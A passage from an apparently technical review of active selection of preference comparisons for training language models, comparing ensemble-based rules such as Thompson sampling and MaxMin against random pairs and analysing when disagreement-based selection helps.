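| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One draw's favourite and another draw's least favourite | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Highest upper bound on the preference probability | +0.120 | +0.339 |
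| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection in both columns. It found good responses, but comparisons between two good responses made poor training data. The rules that did well paired a good response with a bad one. MaxMin does this without an ensemble, but it needs the judge to score all 30 responses. The ensemble therefore helped mainly by finding a large gap in quality without requiring all those scores.

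The poor result for infomax is only partly relevant to maximum-variance selection. Melikidze and colleagues used the same kind of bounds as *RewardUQ*. These bounds can be wide even if the members agree on the gap between the two rewards, in which case the variance of the preference probability is small. They also trained the policies on the finished data by direct preference optimization, which may need clear contrasts more than training a reward model does. With two other training methods, random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better, though only with large data sets.

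In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection did not consistently improve win rate in policies of up to 7 billion weights, although each training cycle took 20 times as long. Their method chose prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then pairs with a large gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities, without using an ensemble. A similar method tested earlier by Liu and colleagues also lost its advantage over random pairs at 6.9 billion weights. These results are evidence against that kind of selection, not directly against using disagreement between reward models. They still suggest that an improving policy already supplies informative responses, which leaves less for any selection rule to add.

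Active selection did prevent some failures in that study. Oh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-weight Gemma model to be harmless, with a safety reward model as the judge. Random selection lowered the model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points between runs, while active selection hardly changed it. The differences were much smaller for the stronger base models.

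Singhal and colleagues report a more favourable result for ensembles. Their method sends only high-disagreement prompts to the judge, using the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones in each batch. It then chooses the pair to compare with the mixed rule. With up to 30,000 labels, it did slightly but consistently better than Liu and colleagues' method on a 1-billion-weight Llama model, and had a clearer advantage on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. On both models, it beat online training on random pairs by a wider margin.

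The disagreement score counts which response each member ranks first, so it ignores how far apart the rewards are. Members could split evenly between two answers whose rewards differ by only 0.01, so the method also needs its filter for comparisons that every member scores as nearly even.

### Why a rough estimate may be enough

Ensembles that give a poor penalty can still be good at choosing labels, because selection only has to rank the candidates. Suppose the value of a label varies between pairs with standard deviation $s$, and its correlation with disagreement is $\rho$. If both are Gaussian, choosing the highest disagreement among 16 independent pairs gives a label whose value is above average by

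$$1.77\,\rho\, s.$$

A perfect estimate would gain $1.77s$, and one with $\rho = 0.36$ would gain $0.64s$, more than a third as much. If $\rho$ is zero, the developer does no worse than with random selection, apart from the wasted computation. Rescaling the disagreement does not change the ranking.

The formula also accounts for cases where selection fails. If all the labels are about equally valuable, $s$ is small and even a perfect ranking gains little, which is one explanation for Gleave and Irving's result. And $\rho$ can be negative, because an ensemble may disagree most about nonsense or about pairs like C and D, whose labels are less useful than average.

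Thompson sampling depends more on scale than maximum-variance selection does. If the members' differences in the earlier table were ten times smaller, the members would still split between A and B. But if A led B by one point on average, shrinking the differences could make every member favour A, and B would no longer be chosen for its score. Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the scale of their ensemble's outputs separately for each method, so their success does not show that an untuned ensemble would do as well.

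Selection has a second advantage over a penalty on a fixed reward model, because it brings in new labels that can correct the mistake that led to them. For example, the reward models that extrapolate a straight line from short summaries predict that people will prefer a summary of length 4 to one of length 2 in 82 percent of comparisons, but the true figure is 27 percent. If the policy starts to write such summaries and people compare them, most of the labels will contradict the ensemble members' predictions, and training on them will lower the line.

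The correction works best for responses that the members overrate. Thompson sampling selects them because their rewards are high, so people soon see them. If every member underrates an unusual but excellent response, neither Thompson sampling nor the mixed rule is likely to select it first, and the mistake can last. Maximum-variance selection also misses it if the members all give it similarly low rewards. Occasionally showing people a random pair would give them a chance to find such responses.

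The advantage disappears when agreement replaces a human label. In Singhal and colleagues' method, the policy learns from the ensemble's own labels on low-disagreement prompts. The ensemble never trains on those labels, so it doesn't reinforce its own errors. But if all the members share a mistake, they agree, so the prompt does not go to the judge and the policy learns the mistake. This use of disagreement needs the members to be right when they agree, and a penalty requires nearly the same thing.
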